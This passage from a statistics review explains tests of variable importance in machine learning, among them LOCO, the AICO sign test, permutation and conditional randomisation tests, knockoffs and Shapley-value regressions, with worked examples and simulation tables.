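More overlap gives more power, but if w is too close to 1, the separate groups become too small for the normal approximation. Chen, Jia and colleagues suggest choosing w so that each separate group has 50 observations, capping w at 0.9. With 500 observations, w is about 0.89. In the weak-variable example, an overlap of 0.9 lowers the number of observations needed from 500,000 to about 28,000. That is still 35 times what the t-test needs, and halving ψ still quadruples the number required.

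They also simulated false rejection rates at a 5% level, with 500 observations and 1,000 repetitions per setting. The outcome depended linearly on some of the variables, and they tested whether two irrelevant variables improved the predictions. They used least squares with 5 variables and the lasso with 1,000.

| How the test compares the errors | Numeric outcome, 5 variables | Numeric outcome, 1,000 variables | Binary outcome, 5 variables | Binary outcome, 1,000 variables |
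|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| Separate data | 5.1% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Same data plus noise | 10.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% | 38.6% |
| Overlapping data | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

The comparison on the same data fails in both of the ways that Williamson and colleagues describe. With least squares it hardly ever rejects, as in the linear calculation above, and with the lasso it rejects three or four times as often as it should. The poor results for added noise suggest that permuting the data is not a reliable way to set the amount of noise.

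With a large enough sample, even a tiny ψ_j becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also test whether ψ_j is below a threshold the analyst considers too small to matter. This test still needs separate data, because the hypothesis includes ψ_j = 0.

### Cheaper refitting

For a neural network, lazy training can replace the refit. The idea is that a trained network needs only small changes to its weights to adapt to the loss of a variable, and for small changes its output is nearly linear in the weights:

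h_θ(x) ≈ h_θ̂(x) + ∇h_θ̂(x) · (θ − θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the weights after training on all the variables, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) replaces X_j by its mean in every observation and finds the changes θ − θ̂ that best restore the predictions. With a binary outcome, this is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which keeps the changes small. The solution is unique, and computing it involves an n × n matrix, however many weights the network has.

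In an earlier version of this idea, from Gao and co-authors in 2022, the approximation error was of order 1/√n, which is as large as the sampling noise and can shift the test statistic away from its null distribution. Singh and colleagues prove that the error can be smaller, but their result requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n / log n, which is about 27 at 100,000 observations. They also assume that the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix fall quickly. They could not prove this for their networks and checked it by simulation. They also support it with an intuition about networks that have far more weights than observations, which are very different from the networks that the first condition allows.

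Lazy training reduces computation but doesn't solve the problem under the null hypothesis. If the two predictors converge to the same function, their errors cancel regardless of the training method, so the test still needs one of the repairs.

### Masking a variable without refitting

A paired test does not need a standard error if it uses only the sign of each observation's loss difference. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* recommends a sign test or a Wilcoxon test for a method that resamples the variable. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn base *AICO* (add-in covariates) on an exact sign test. Neither method refits the model.

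The AICO test starts from one trained model f and a reference value v for X_j. For a continuous variable, v is usually the mean in the training data. For a binary variable, it is whichever value the observation does not have. The effect of the variable on test observation i is the rise in loss when v replaces x_ij:

Δ_i = ℓ(f(x_i with x_ij replaced by v), y_i) − ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The null hypothesis is that, given the trained model, the median of Δ in the population is at most zero. In other words, masking the variable makes the prediction worse for no more than half of the population.

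The test statistic is the number of positive effects among the N test observations. If the median is zero, each effect is positive with probability ½, so this count follows a binomial distribution with N trials. If the median is negative, large counts are even less likely. The null distribution therefore holds at any sample size and for any model, provided the test observations are independent and the effects have a continuous distribution with a single median.

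Suppose N = 10. With fair coin flips, the probability of nine or more positive effects is 11/1024, about 1.1%, and the probability of exactly eight is 45/1024, about 4.4%. Rejecting at nine or more uses too little of the 5% level, and rejecting at eight or more uses 5.5%, slightly too much. The exact test always rejects at nine or ten and rejects at eight with probability 0.893, because

11/1024 + 0.893 × 45/1024 = 0.05

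With eight positive effects, the decision therefore depends partly on a random draw. The AICO paper suggests reporting an interval for the p-value instead, which here runs from 0.011 to 0.055. With seven, the interval runs from 0.055 to 0.172, and the test does not reject. Randomisation matters little when N is large, because each possible count then has a small probability.

The power depends only on N and on the share of positive effects. If masking makes 51% of predictions worse, the test needs about 15,500 observations for 80% power. In the running example, with f(x) = x1² and v = 0, the effect of X1 is x1⁴ + 2 x1² ε. About 65% of these effects are positive, so 70 observations are enough for the same power.

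### What the AICO null means

Suppose that f is the true regression function and the loss is squared error. Write D for the change f(x) − f(x with x_j replaced by v). Then

Δ = (ε + D)² − ε² = D² + 2 D ε

In a linear model, D is β_j (x_j − v), so the mean of Δ is β_j² Var(X_j) when v is the mean of X_j. The test, however, concerns the median of Δ. When X_j is binary, D is β_j or −β_j, and the median is exactly β_j² if the noise is symmetric around zero. In the AICO paper's simulation, a binary variable with a coefficient of 5 had an estimated median effect of 24.99.

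For a continuous variable, the median effect also depends on the distribution of X_j. In the same simulation, a standard normal variable with a coefficient of 6 had a median effect of 15.8, although its mean effect is 36. The median of a squared standard normal variable is 0.455, and 0.455 × 36 is 16.4. Noise accounts for the difference between 16.4 and 15.8. Ranking variables by their median effects therefore puts the binary variable first, even though its coefficient is smaller.

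The expression for Δ also shows that the AICO null is equivalent to conditional independence under two conditions. The first is that f is the true regression function and the noise is independent of all the variables and symmetric, with a density that is positive around zero. The second is that masking changes either everyone's prediction or nobody's. Under the first condition, Δ is positive with probability above ½ whenever D is not zero. So if masking changes everyone's prediction, the median of Δ is positive and the null hypothesis is false. If masking changes nobody's prediction, every effect is zero, and the test never rejects because it counts zeros as non-positive.

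The mean and median loss of accuracy can disagree if a variable matters only to a minority. Suppose a drug dose affects recovery only in the 30% of patients who carry a certain gene. Masking the dose makes the prediction worse for at most 30% of patients, so the null hypothesis of AICO, which tests the median, is true although the dose matters. Skewed noise can also hide a variable, since the median of the noise is usually not zero even when its mean is.

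In practice f is a trained model, and the null hypothesis can be false for a variable that is irrelevant in the population. Suppose that Y = X1 + ε, that X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and that training gave

f(x) = 0.91 x1 + 0.1 x2

This model is accurate, and X2 makes up for the slightly low coefficient of X1. Masking x2 with its mean of 0 removes that correction, which makes the predictions worse for about 51% of observations. With 15,500 test observations, X2 would be significant under the AICO test in four samples out of five. Retraining the model without X2, as LOCO does, would move the coefficient of X1 back towards 1.

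In simulations for the AICO paper, an irrelevant variable correlated with a relevant one was rarely significant in the AICO test until the correlation came close to 1. When the two variables were identical, both were significant, whereas their LOCO importance would be zero.

Like shuffling, masking can force the model to extrapolate. In the running example, when x2 = 2, x1 is usually near 1.8, so a masked value of 0 is more than four standard deviations away. The AICO paper suggests taking reference values from similar observations instead.

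Using the median matters most in classification, where one class is often rare. Suppose that 20% of borrowers default, and that masking a variable raises the loss by 1 for them and lowers it by 0.05 for everyone else. The average loss rises by 0.16, so the variable is useful, but the median effect is −0.05, so the AICO null is true.

The paper analyses data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, 7,500 of whom were used for the test. The test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level for 9 of 23 variables: six monthly records of late payment, marital status, sex and age. It did not reject for the credit limit, education, or any of the amounts billed or paid. The median effect of the most recent payment was −0.012, so masking it improved the prediction for most cardholders, but it could still help to identify the minority who default.

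## Null distributions made by resampling the variable

The sign test in AICO has an exact null distribution because it uses only the signs of the loss differences, not their sizes. Resampling lets an analyst use any importance score without discarding sizes, even if nobody can derive the score's distribution. The analyst alters the data so that the variable cannot matter, recomputes the score on many altered copies, and checks whether the original score is unusually high among them. Racine's bootstrap did this with artificial outcomes from a fitted regression. Shuffling or redrawing values needs no model of the outcome, but the choice of what to shuffle or redraw determines the null hypothesis.

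### Shuffling the outcome

One option is to shuffle the outcome Y across observations and retrain the model each time. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, did this because random forests tend to favour categorical variables with many categories. Comparing each variable's score with its own scores on shuffled outcomes removes that advantage. To reduce the number of shuffles needed, they fitted a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the scores from shuffled outcomes and calculated the p-value from the fitted distribution.

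Shuffling Y preserves the correlations between the variables but breaks the link between Y and all of them. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes the resulting scores as estimates under the complete null hypothesis, in which no variable is associated with Y. That hypothesis is false in the running example because X1 is associated with Y. A forest that sometimes splits on X2 as a stand-in for X1 gives X2 a higher score than it would if Y were shuffled, so the test can reject the null hypothesis for X2 even though X2 adds nothing.

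The test can also reject too rarely. Suppose Y = X1 + ε, and the score of X2 is the absolute value of its coefficient in a linear regression of Y on both variables. Shuffling Y turns the effect of X1 into extra noise, which doubles the noise variance from 1 to 2. The simulated null distribution is then too wide by a factor of 1.41, and a nominal 5% test rejects for X2 in only about 0.6% of samples.

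### Shuffling one variable

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, leaves Y alone and shuffles only X_j:

PI_j = (1/n) Σ_i [ℓ(f(x_i with x_ij replaced by x_π(i)j), y_i) − ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)]

where π is a random reordering of the observations. Breiman measured the errors of each tree on the observations that the tree had not been trained on. The method works with any model and needs no refitting, which explains much of its popularity.

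Shuffling X_j breaks its link with both Y and the other variables, X_-j. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) points out that the null hypothesis is then that X_j is independent of Y and X_-j together. A test can reject this hypothesis because X_j is related to the other variables, even if X_j adds no information about Y beyond what they provide.

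Breaking the variable's link to the other predictors also forces the model to predict where it has no data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

In their simulation, ten variables had known linear effects on the outcome, and two of them, X1 and X2, had a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 observations, random forests and neural networks ranked X1 and X2 above three independent variables with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Linear regression ranked the variables correctly, because permutation importance in a linear model is twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance, and does not depend directly on correlations with other variables.

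The difference comes from how flexible models extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 observations of a model in which Y was X1 plus a little noise, and X2 was correlated with X1 but irrelevant. The forests' predictions depended on X1 alone where there were data, but on both variables in the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other low. Shuffling puts many observations in those corners, where a tree predicts from whichever populated region shares a leaf with the corner, and that region may lie along either axis.

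A linear model avoids the distorted ranking, but a test based on shuffling can still fail. Take Y = X1 + ε, with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, and the trained model from the discussion of AICO, f(x) = 0.91 x1 + 0.1 x2. Shuffling X2 raises the mean squared error by

2 × 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.0162

The factors are the coefficient of X2, the error in the coefficient of X1, and the correlation. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) derive the general version for linear models in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* and note that it does not shrink as the test set grows. With about 1,900 test observations, a one-sided 5% test of the rise in error would reject the null hypothesis for X2 in four samples out of five.

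If the replacement values had kept their correlation of 0.9 with X1, the expected error would not have risen. Generating such values requires a model of how X2 depends on X1. Hooker and Mentch later added Zhou as a third author and retitled their paper to state that variable importance requires at least one more model.

### The conditional randomisation test

Candès and colleagues turned redrawing into an exact test of conditional independence. It relies on the model-X assumption that the analyst knows the distribution of the variables, and so the distribution of X_j given X_-j. The analyst chooses any importance score T and proceeds as follows:

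1. Compute T on the real data.
2. For every observation, draw a new value of X_j from its distribution given that observation's X_-j, without looking at Y. Keep everything else the same and recompute T.
3. Repeat step 2 K times to get the scores T_1, …, T_K.
4. Compute the p-value

p = (1 + number of T_k that are at least T) / (K + 1)

To see why the test is valid, suppose X_j is independent of Y given X_-j. Then, given X_-j and Y, the real column of X_j is a draw from the distribution of X_j given X_-j, just like the redrawn columns. The K + 1 columns are therefore exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, and so are their scores. Without ties, the real score is equally likely to have any rank. The p-value is at most 5% only if the real score is in the top 5%, which happens with probability at most 5%. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

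The 1 in the formula counts the real data set. Without it, an analyst using 19 redraws would get a p-value of exactly zero in one sample out of 20 under the null hypothesis.

In the running example, the distribution of X2 given X1 is normal with mean 0.9 x1 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. An observation with x1 = 2 therefore gets a new x2 drawn with mean 1.8 and standard deviation of about 0.44. Suppose there are 100 observations and the score is the sample covariance between Y and X2², which can detect a curved relation. Its population value is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, even though X2 adds nothing once X1 is known. Shuffling X2 would give scores centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the real score would almost always look extreme. Redrawing X2 given X1 produces scores centred near 1.62 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, and the real score is one more draw from the same distribution.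 If 430 of 999 redrawn scores are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (430 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.431.

The analyst redraws X1 from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 x2 and variance 0.19. The real score is about 2, while the redrawn scores are centred near 1.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, because redrawing removes the information in X1 that X2 does not contain. The test therefore usually rejects the null hypothesis.

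A poor score reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid. With the absolute linear coefficient as the score, the test would reject for X1 in about 11% of large samples, and adding observations would not raise that rate. A badly trained network would also reduce power without affecting the false rejection rate.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relation between Y and the variables, but it requires knowing the distribution of X_j given the other variables. This requirement is also why the test doesn't contradict a theorem that no useful test is valid for every distribution. Candès and colleagues list situations where assuming this knowledge is reasonable. Experimenters may set the variables themselves, as in gene knockout experiments. In other cases, there may be many observations of the variables without outcomes, or scientists may understand the variables better than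 the outcome, as with genetic variants and a complex disease.

They argue that the classical approach also assumes a lot, since it models Y given the variables, and that it can fail even when that model is right. They simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables, none of which affected Y, and the standard p-value for a coefficient was below 5% in 17% of the data sets.

### Fewer refits

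If the score requires training a model, the conditional randomisation test trains K + 1 models for each variable. *Semi-knockoffs* describes two ways of reducing this computation. One is the holdout randomisation test, which Tansey and co-authors published in 2022. The analyst trains one model on part of the data and uses its error on the rest as the score, so redrawing X_j in the held-out data requires only new predictions. Scoring the model on its own training data would make the test invalid. The model fits some of the noise in the real column of X_j during training, so the real values would tend to give lower error than redrawn ones even for an irrelevant variable. Splitting the data lowers power, as it does in LOCO.

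Katsevich, Janson and co-authors avoid the split with the distilled conditional randomisation test, also from 2022. The analyst regresses Y on X_-j once, with any learning method, and tests whether X_j explains what is left over. Each redraw repeats only this last, cheap step. If that step looks only for a linear association, the test can miss a curved one. In the running example, regressing Y on X2 leaves

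X1² − 0.81 X2² − 0.19 + ε

which is uncorrelated with X1, so a linear last step would find almost nothing.

Another variant, the conditional permutation test of Berrett and co-authors, shuffles the observed values of X_j instead of drawing new ones. It favours orderings that assign each observation a value that is plausible given its other variables. Shuffling does not reduce the number of refits.

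### False discoveries among many variables

A geneticist may test thousands of variables at once, and testing each at the 5% level then gives little protection against false discoveries. If 50 of 1,000 variables matter and each test has 80% power, the geneticist will select about 40 of the 50 along with about 48 of the 950 irrelevant variables, so more than half of the discoveries will be false.

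The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

where R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m p-values and a target rate q, the analyst finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q r / m, and rejects the r hypotheses with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 variables and q = 10%, for example, 40 rejections require p-values of at most 0.004.

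Combining this procedure with the conditional randomisation test takes a lot of computation. A p-value of 0.004 requires at least 249 redraws, so 1,000 variables require about 250,000 scores, each of which may involve training a model. Benjamini–Hochberg provably controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are independent or dependent in certain ways, but the p-values of correlated variables may meet neither condition.

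### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès devised a way to control the false discovery rate in linear regression without p-values, and Candès and colleagues extended it to any relation between Y and the variables. The analyst creates one artificial copy of each variable, called a knockoff, and trains a single model on the original variables and the knockoffs together. The knockoffs are negative controls, and the analyst selects a variable only if its importance in the model clearly exceeds its knockoff's.

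The knockoffs must satisfy the swap property. Exchanging any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. With two variables, for example,

(X1, X2, X̃1, X̃2) must have the same distribution as (X1, X̃2, X̃1, X2)

The analyst must also create the knockoffs without looking at Y.

Redrawing each variable separately is not enough to satisfy the swap property. In the running example, if the analyst redraws X1 given X2 and X2 given X1, the two new columns have a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73, but the property requires 0.9. For normal variables with variance 1, Candès and colleagues give each knockoff the same correlations as its original with the other variables and their knockoffs. The correlation between a variable and its own knockoff can be lower, and a lower value is better because it makes the two easier to tell apart in the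 model. In the running example, this correlation cannot be below 0.8 for both variables at once.

After training, the analyst computes an importance score Z_j for each variable and Z̃_j for its knockoff, and takes the difference

W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j

The scores can be lasso coefficients or forest importances, provided that swapping a variable with its knockoff swaps their scores and leaves the others unchanged. Such a swap then changes only the sign of W_j. If X_j is irrelevant given the other variables, the swap doesn't change the joint distribution of the variables, their knockoffs and Y, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of the W_j, the signs of W_j for all irrelevant variables are independent fair coin flips.

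The filter uses these signs to count false discoveries. For any threshold t, about as many irrelevant variables lie above t as below −t. The number of W_j at or below −t is therefore an estimate, on the high side, of the number of false discoveries above t. The analyst takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every variable with W_j ≥ t. If 22 variables are above t and one is below −t, the ratio is 2/22, or 9%, and a target of 10% allows all 22.

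Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, review the proof that the filter controls the false discovery rate. Let V be the number of irrelevant variables above t and A the number of irrelevant variables below −t. The false discovery proportion is the ratio in the filter multiplied by a number that is at most V/(1 + A). The ratio is at most q whenever the filter selects any variables. If there are m_0 irrelevant variables and t is close to zero, V counts heads in m_0 fair coin flips, and the expected value of V/(1 + A) is 1 − 2^(−m_0), which is below 1. This expected value cannot increase as t rises, even though the filter uses the data to decide where to stop. The false discovery rate is therefore at most q at any sample size.

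Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to data from a British study of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. In simulations, they found the conditional randomisation test more powerful than knockoffs, but it required a huge amount of computation.

The knockoff filter also selects either nothing or at least 1/q variables, because the numerator of its ratio is at least 1. At a target of 5%, that minimum is 20, so the filter can never select X1 in the running example, which has only two variables. Luo and colleagues fix this by adding a separate test for each variable that the filter leaves out. They set the test's threshold so that the total false discovery rate stays below q, and they keep every variable that the filter selects.

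Strong correlation between variables is a harder problem because it can force the knockoffs to be nearly identical to the originals. The sign of W_j is then mostly noise, even for a variable that matters. Luo and colleagues report that their method only partly solves this.

### When the distribution is an estimate

Analysts rarely know the distribution of the variables exactly. Replacing one variable at a time is easier, because it requires only the distribution of that variable, X_j, given the others. Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact test does this. They train one model, replace X_j with its knockoff in held-out data, and use a t-test to check whether the average error has risen. For small samples they use Fisher's exact test instead. Unlike the knockoff filter, their method gives each variable a p-value and a confidence interval, works with learning methods that don't provide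 importance scores, and doesn't require a minimum number of discoveries.

*Semi-knockoffs* argues that the t-test is invalid here for the same reason as with LOCO, because the variance of the loss differences vanishes under the null hypothesis. That seems too strong. If the replacement values come from the true distribution and the model is fixed, the expected difference is exactly zero under the null hypothesis, and the t-statistic doesn't depend on the scale of the differences. The normal approximation is more doubtful for a forest that seldom splits on X_j, since most of the differences are then zero. The sign and Wilcoxon tests recommended in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* don't need this approximation, and they are exact if the replacement values come from the true distribution.

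Chamma and colleagues warn that even small errors in the distribution of the knockoffs can lead to large errors in the test. They use a simpler replacement, known as conditional permutation importance. The analyst estimates ν(X_-j), the expected value of X_j given the others, and shuffles only the residuals:

new x_ij = ν̂(x_i,-j) + (x_π(i)j − ν̂(x_π(i),-j))

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* describes an earlier version that shuffles values within groups of similar observations and uses the forest's split points to define the groups.

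*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (first released in 2025) proves that conditional permutation importance is doubly robust. The estimated importance of an irrelevant variable goes to zero if either the estimated distribution of X_j or the trained model is accurate. The linear example f(x) = 0.91 x1 + 0.1 x2 shows why. Suppose the analyst wrongly estimates the correlation between X1 and X2 as 0.8 and redraws X2 accordingly. The error rises by

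2 × 0.1 × 0.09 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.0018

This is a product of the model's reliance on X2, its error in the coefficient of X1, and the error in the correlation, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. Ordinary shuffling amounts to estimating the correlation as 0, which gives the 0.0162 above. For LOCO to give zero, the estimation errors of two separately trained models have to cancel. For a linear model with normal variables, the bias for an irrelevant variable shrinks like 1/n² with conditional permutation if the two regressions are trained on separate samples, and like 1/n with LOCO.

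A small bias can still make a test reject too often if the test set is large. With the wrong correlation of 0.8, a nominal 5% t-test would reject the null hypothesis for X2 in about 10% of samples with 1,000 test observations and in about 33% with 10,000. Double robustness ensures that the estimated importance approaches zero as the training data grow, but this doesn't guarantee a false rejection rate of 5%.

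*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* also bounds the false rejection rate of the Wilcoxon test at any sample size. The rate is at most the level of the test plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of the redrawn column. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the analyst of the running example estimates the slope of X2 on X1 from N separate observations and then tests on n, the distance is typically around 0.4 √(n/N). Even with 100 times as many observations for the slope as for the test, the bound allows a false rejection rate of about 9% at the 5% level. The actual rate may be much lower, because the bound does not depend on the model's accuracy.

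Shuffling residuals also assumes that the noise around ν(X_-j) has the same distribution whatever the other variables are. Normal variables satisfy this, but many others do not. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) shuffled residuals for two variables that are uniform between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95. Some of the new points fell outside the range of the data, since a value near 1 can receive a positive residual. To prevent this, they convert each variable to the corresponding quantiles of a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals there, and convert back, which keeps every value within its observed range.

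They prove that the new points have the right distribution if the variables follow a Gaussian copula, meaning the converted variables are jointly normal. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* questions the use of such models in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate.

Borgonovo and colleagues also show that when the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly, ordinary shuffling gives twice the decorrelated importance that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed, and conditional shuffling gives twice the LOCO target. For X1 in the running example, these are 4 and about 1.38. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* attributes the factor of 2 to the randomness of a single redraw. Averaging the model's predictions over M redraws before computing the loss reduces the factor to 1 + 1/M, which the analyst can divide out to recover the LOCO target.

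### Two redraws instead of one

The methods that score a trained model compare real values with redrawn ones, so they need held-out data. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) avoids the split by comparing two redrawn versions of X_j. One version is a prediction of X_j from the other variables plus a shuffled residual. The other version does the same, but also uses Y to make the prediction:

A_i = ν̂(x_i,-j) + shuffled residual

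B_i = ρ̂(x_i,-j, y_i) + shuffled residual

The analyst puts each version into the trained model and compares the losses observation by observation with a Wilcoxon test. If X_j is conditionally independent of Y, knowing Y does not help to predict X_j, so ν and ρ are the same function and neither version should do better. If X_j matters, B tends to be closer to the real values and gives smaller losses. The analyst can train the model on all the data because neither version is the original column. A second variant of the method turns the loss differences into statistics for the knockoff filter and controls the false discovery rate without requiring the swap property.

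The paper proves that the p-values are valid at any sample size if the analyst knows ν and ρ, but in practice both are estimated. For regularised linear regressions, it proves that adding an irrelevant input changes the coefficients by an amount of order 1/√n, and that the distributions of the two losses differ by a similar amount. This does not guarantee the level, because if the probability of a positive loss difference moves from ½ by an amount of order 1/√n, the number of positive differences among n shifts by an amount comparable to its standard deviation. The paper conjectures that the signs from the estimated versions still behave like fair coin flips. It supports this with double robustness and with simulations in which the loss differences for an irrelevant variable were symmetric around zero for forests, gradient boosting and neural networks.

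Using a simple regression for ρ can also reduce power. In the running example, Y is uncorrelated with both X1 and X2, so the best linear prediction of X1 is 0.9 X2 whether or not Y is included. The two versions of X1 then have the same distribution, and the test has almost no power to detect X1. A flexible regression could capture the fact that X1 is far from zero when Y is large, but the paper's stability theorem does not cover such regressions.

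## Tests built on Shapley values

The conditional randomisation test works with any importance score, including a Shapley value. But exact Shapley values for ten variables take 512 comparisons per variable, and the test would repeat them for every redraw. Researchers have therefore designed p-values specifically for Shapley values. These tests have quite different null hypotheses, and some reject the null for a redundant variable, such as X2 in the running example, even when they work as intended.

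### Regressing the outcome on the attributions

SHAP values add up to the prediction, so they turn any model into a sum of columns, one per variable. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, written at the Bank of England, treats these columns as the variables of a linear regression:

Y = φ_0 + β_1 φ_1(x) + … + β_p φ_p(x) + error

The null hypothesis is β_j ≤ 0, and the test uses the ordinary regression t statistic with its usual null distribution. The test is one-sided because the SHAP column already contains the direction of the effect. For example, if house prices fall with age, old houses have negative attributions for age, and the coefficient of that column should still be positive.

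For a linear model, the procedure returns the classical test. The SHAP column of X_j is b_j (x_j − mean of x_j), which is the centered column multiplied by its coefficient. Rescaling a column changes its coefficient but not the size of its t statistic. So if the analyst fits both regressions to the same data, every new coefficient is 1 and every new t statistic is the absolute value of the old one.

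A coefficient of 1 means the model's estimate of the effect needs no rescaling. If Y = X1 + ε and the model is f(x) = 0.91 x1 + 0.1 x2, the SHAP column of X1 is 0.91 x1. Its coefficient is 1/0.91, about 1.10, because the model understates the effect. An overfitted model exaggerates effects and tends to get coefficients below 1. Joseph argues that the true coefficient can only be 0 or 1, since a model with enough data either learns an effect correctly or learns that there is none. He calls an estimated effect robust if its confidence interval excludes 0 and includes 1. Weak and strong effects both have a true coefficient of 1, so the coefficient doesn't measure importance. Joseph therefore also reports each variable's share of the total absolute attribution.

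In the running example, if a model has learned f(x) = x1², the Shapley values for X1 form the column x1² − 1. With 100 observations, that column's t statistic is about 14, the same as if the analyst had added X1² to the regression by hand.

The SHAP values should come from data that the model was not trained on. Even in the linear case, a one-sided 5% test on the training data rejects whenever the original t statistic is beyond ±1.645, which happens 10% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. The error is much larger for flexible models. Suppose X_j is unrelated to everything else, and the model represents its effect as a weighted sum of ten fixed curves. Least squares fits the ten weights to the noise, so the SHAP column correlates with the noise by construction. Its squared t statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom instead of the one that the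 test assumes, and the test rejects in about 99% of samples. Tests of a zero coefficient therefore need not stay valid in large samples without splitting the data, although Joseph writes that they do.

For a linear model, the test on held-out data is exactly the one-sided t-test on those data, in the direction the training data suggested. The test also corrects some errors in the model. For f(x) = 0.91 x1 + 0.1 x2, masking or shuffling x2 makes the predictions worse, but in the Shapley regression the X1 column absorbs the error and the coefficient of X2 is zero.

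The regression can rescale a SHAP column but not change its shape. Suppose a model for the running example has learned a curve proportional to |x1| instead of x1², with a small term in x2² that makes up for part of the difference. The two curves in x1 have a correlation of 0.94, so the model predicts fairly well. But with 200 test observations, the t statistic of X2 is centred near 2.8, and the test will usually reject. The t statistic does not depend on the scale of the column, so a variable can be highly significant even when the model hardly uses it.

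Joseph deals with this by limiting the size of the test set. If the model's error shrinks like m^(−ξ) with m training observations, the test set may have at most m^(2ξ) observations. He estimated ξ at 0.25 for random forests in a simulation, which allows 100 test observations for 10,000 training observations. Using all the data then requires training about 101 models, one per fold. He takes the median of the results over the folds, so the overall error rate can be twice the level used within each fold.

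His simulation had a randomly assigned treatment T and the outcome

Y = T + T × X1 + X1 × X2 + noise

He split each model's predictions into main effects and pairwise interactions, which gave six columns. As the sample grew from 10 to 10,000, the coefficients of the three terms in the formula approached 1, and the confidence intervals for the other three mostly included 0. With 25 repetitions per sample size, a test with a true error rate of 5% would produce about one false rejection, so there are too few repetitions to check whether the level is right.

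The result also depends on the version of SHAP. Joseph calls his version conditional, but his formula draws the missing values from a background data set regardless of the known ones, as interventional SHAP does. With truly conditional SHAP, the attribution of X2 in the running example is 0.405 (x2² − 1), and since the attributions add up to the prediction,

Y = 1 + φ_1 + φ_2 + ε

The true coefficient of X2 is now 1, not 0. With 100 test observations its t statistic is about 4.7, although X2 is redundant and the model doesn't use it.

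### Shuffling attributions among similar patients

Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, test SHAP values in clinical prediction. Their null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of φ_j given φ_-j, the sum of all the other attributions. The hypothesis concerns one trained model, and the test doesn't account for the randomness of training.

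They propose two tests, both on patients the model has not seen. The likelihood-ratio test, which is close to Joseph's regression, compares the fit of a regression on all the SHAP columns with the fit after dropping column j. The blockwise permutation test does not assume a linear form. It sorts the test patients into pairs or blocks with similar values of φ_-j and shuffles φ_j within each block, which breaks any link between φ_j and the outcome but roughly preserves the link between φ_j and φ_-j. Repeating the shuffle gives the null distribution, so the analyst doesn't need a model of how the variables depend on each other. The matching has to be close, because if the patients in a block still differ in φ_-j, and φ_j is correlated with it, part of the effect of the other variables will look like an effect of X_j.

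They use both symmetric and asymmetric conditional SHAP. The asymmetric version, which Frye and co-authors introduced in 2020, averages only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. Here the genes always come before the stage of the disease, so they get credit for the effect they have through the stage. In the running example, the asymmetric attribution of X2 is zero if X1 influences X2, and 0.81 (x2² − 1), twice its symmetric attribution, if X2 influences X1.

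Their data describe 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or another event. They trained a random forest on 676 patients, using 500 genes, summaries of those genes, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour site, and tested it on the other 169. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which reflects how well the predictions rank patients by time to relapse and is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.754 with the genes and 0.731 without them, so a LOCO analysis would have assigned the genes little importance. The table gives the p-values.

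| Variable or group | Likelihood ratio, symmetric | Likelihood ratio, asymmetric | Permutation, symmetric | Permutation, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gene variables | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Gene summaries only | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| Tumour stage | 0.0000002 | 0.000007 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Sex | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.031 | 0.23 |
| Age | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

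The permutation test mostly gives larger p-values, as tests with fewer assumptions usually do. The choice between symmetric and asymmetric attributions changes the conclusions about sex and the gene summaries because it changes the null hypothesis.

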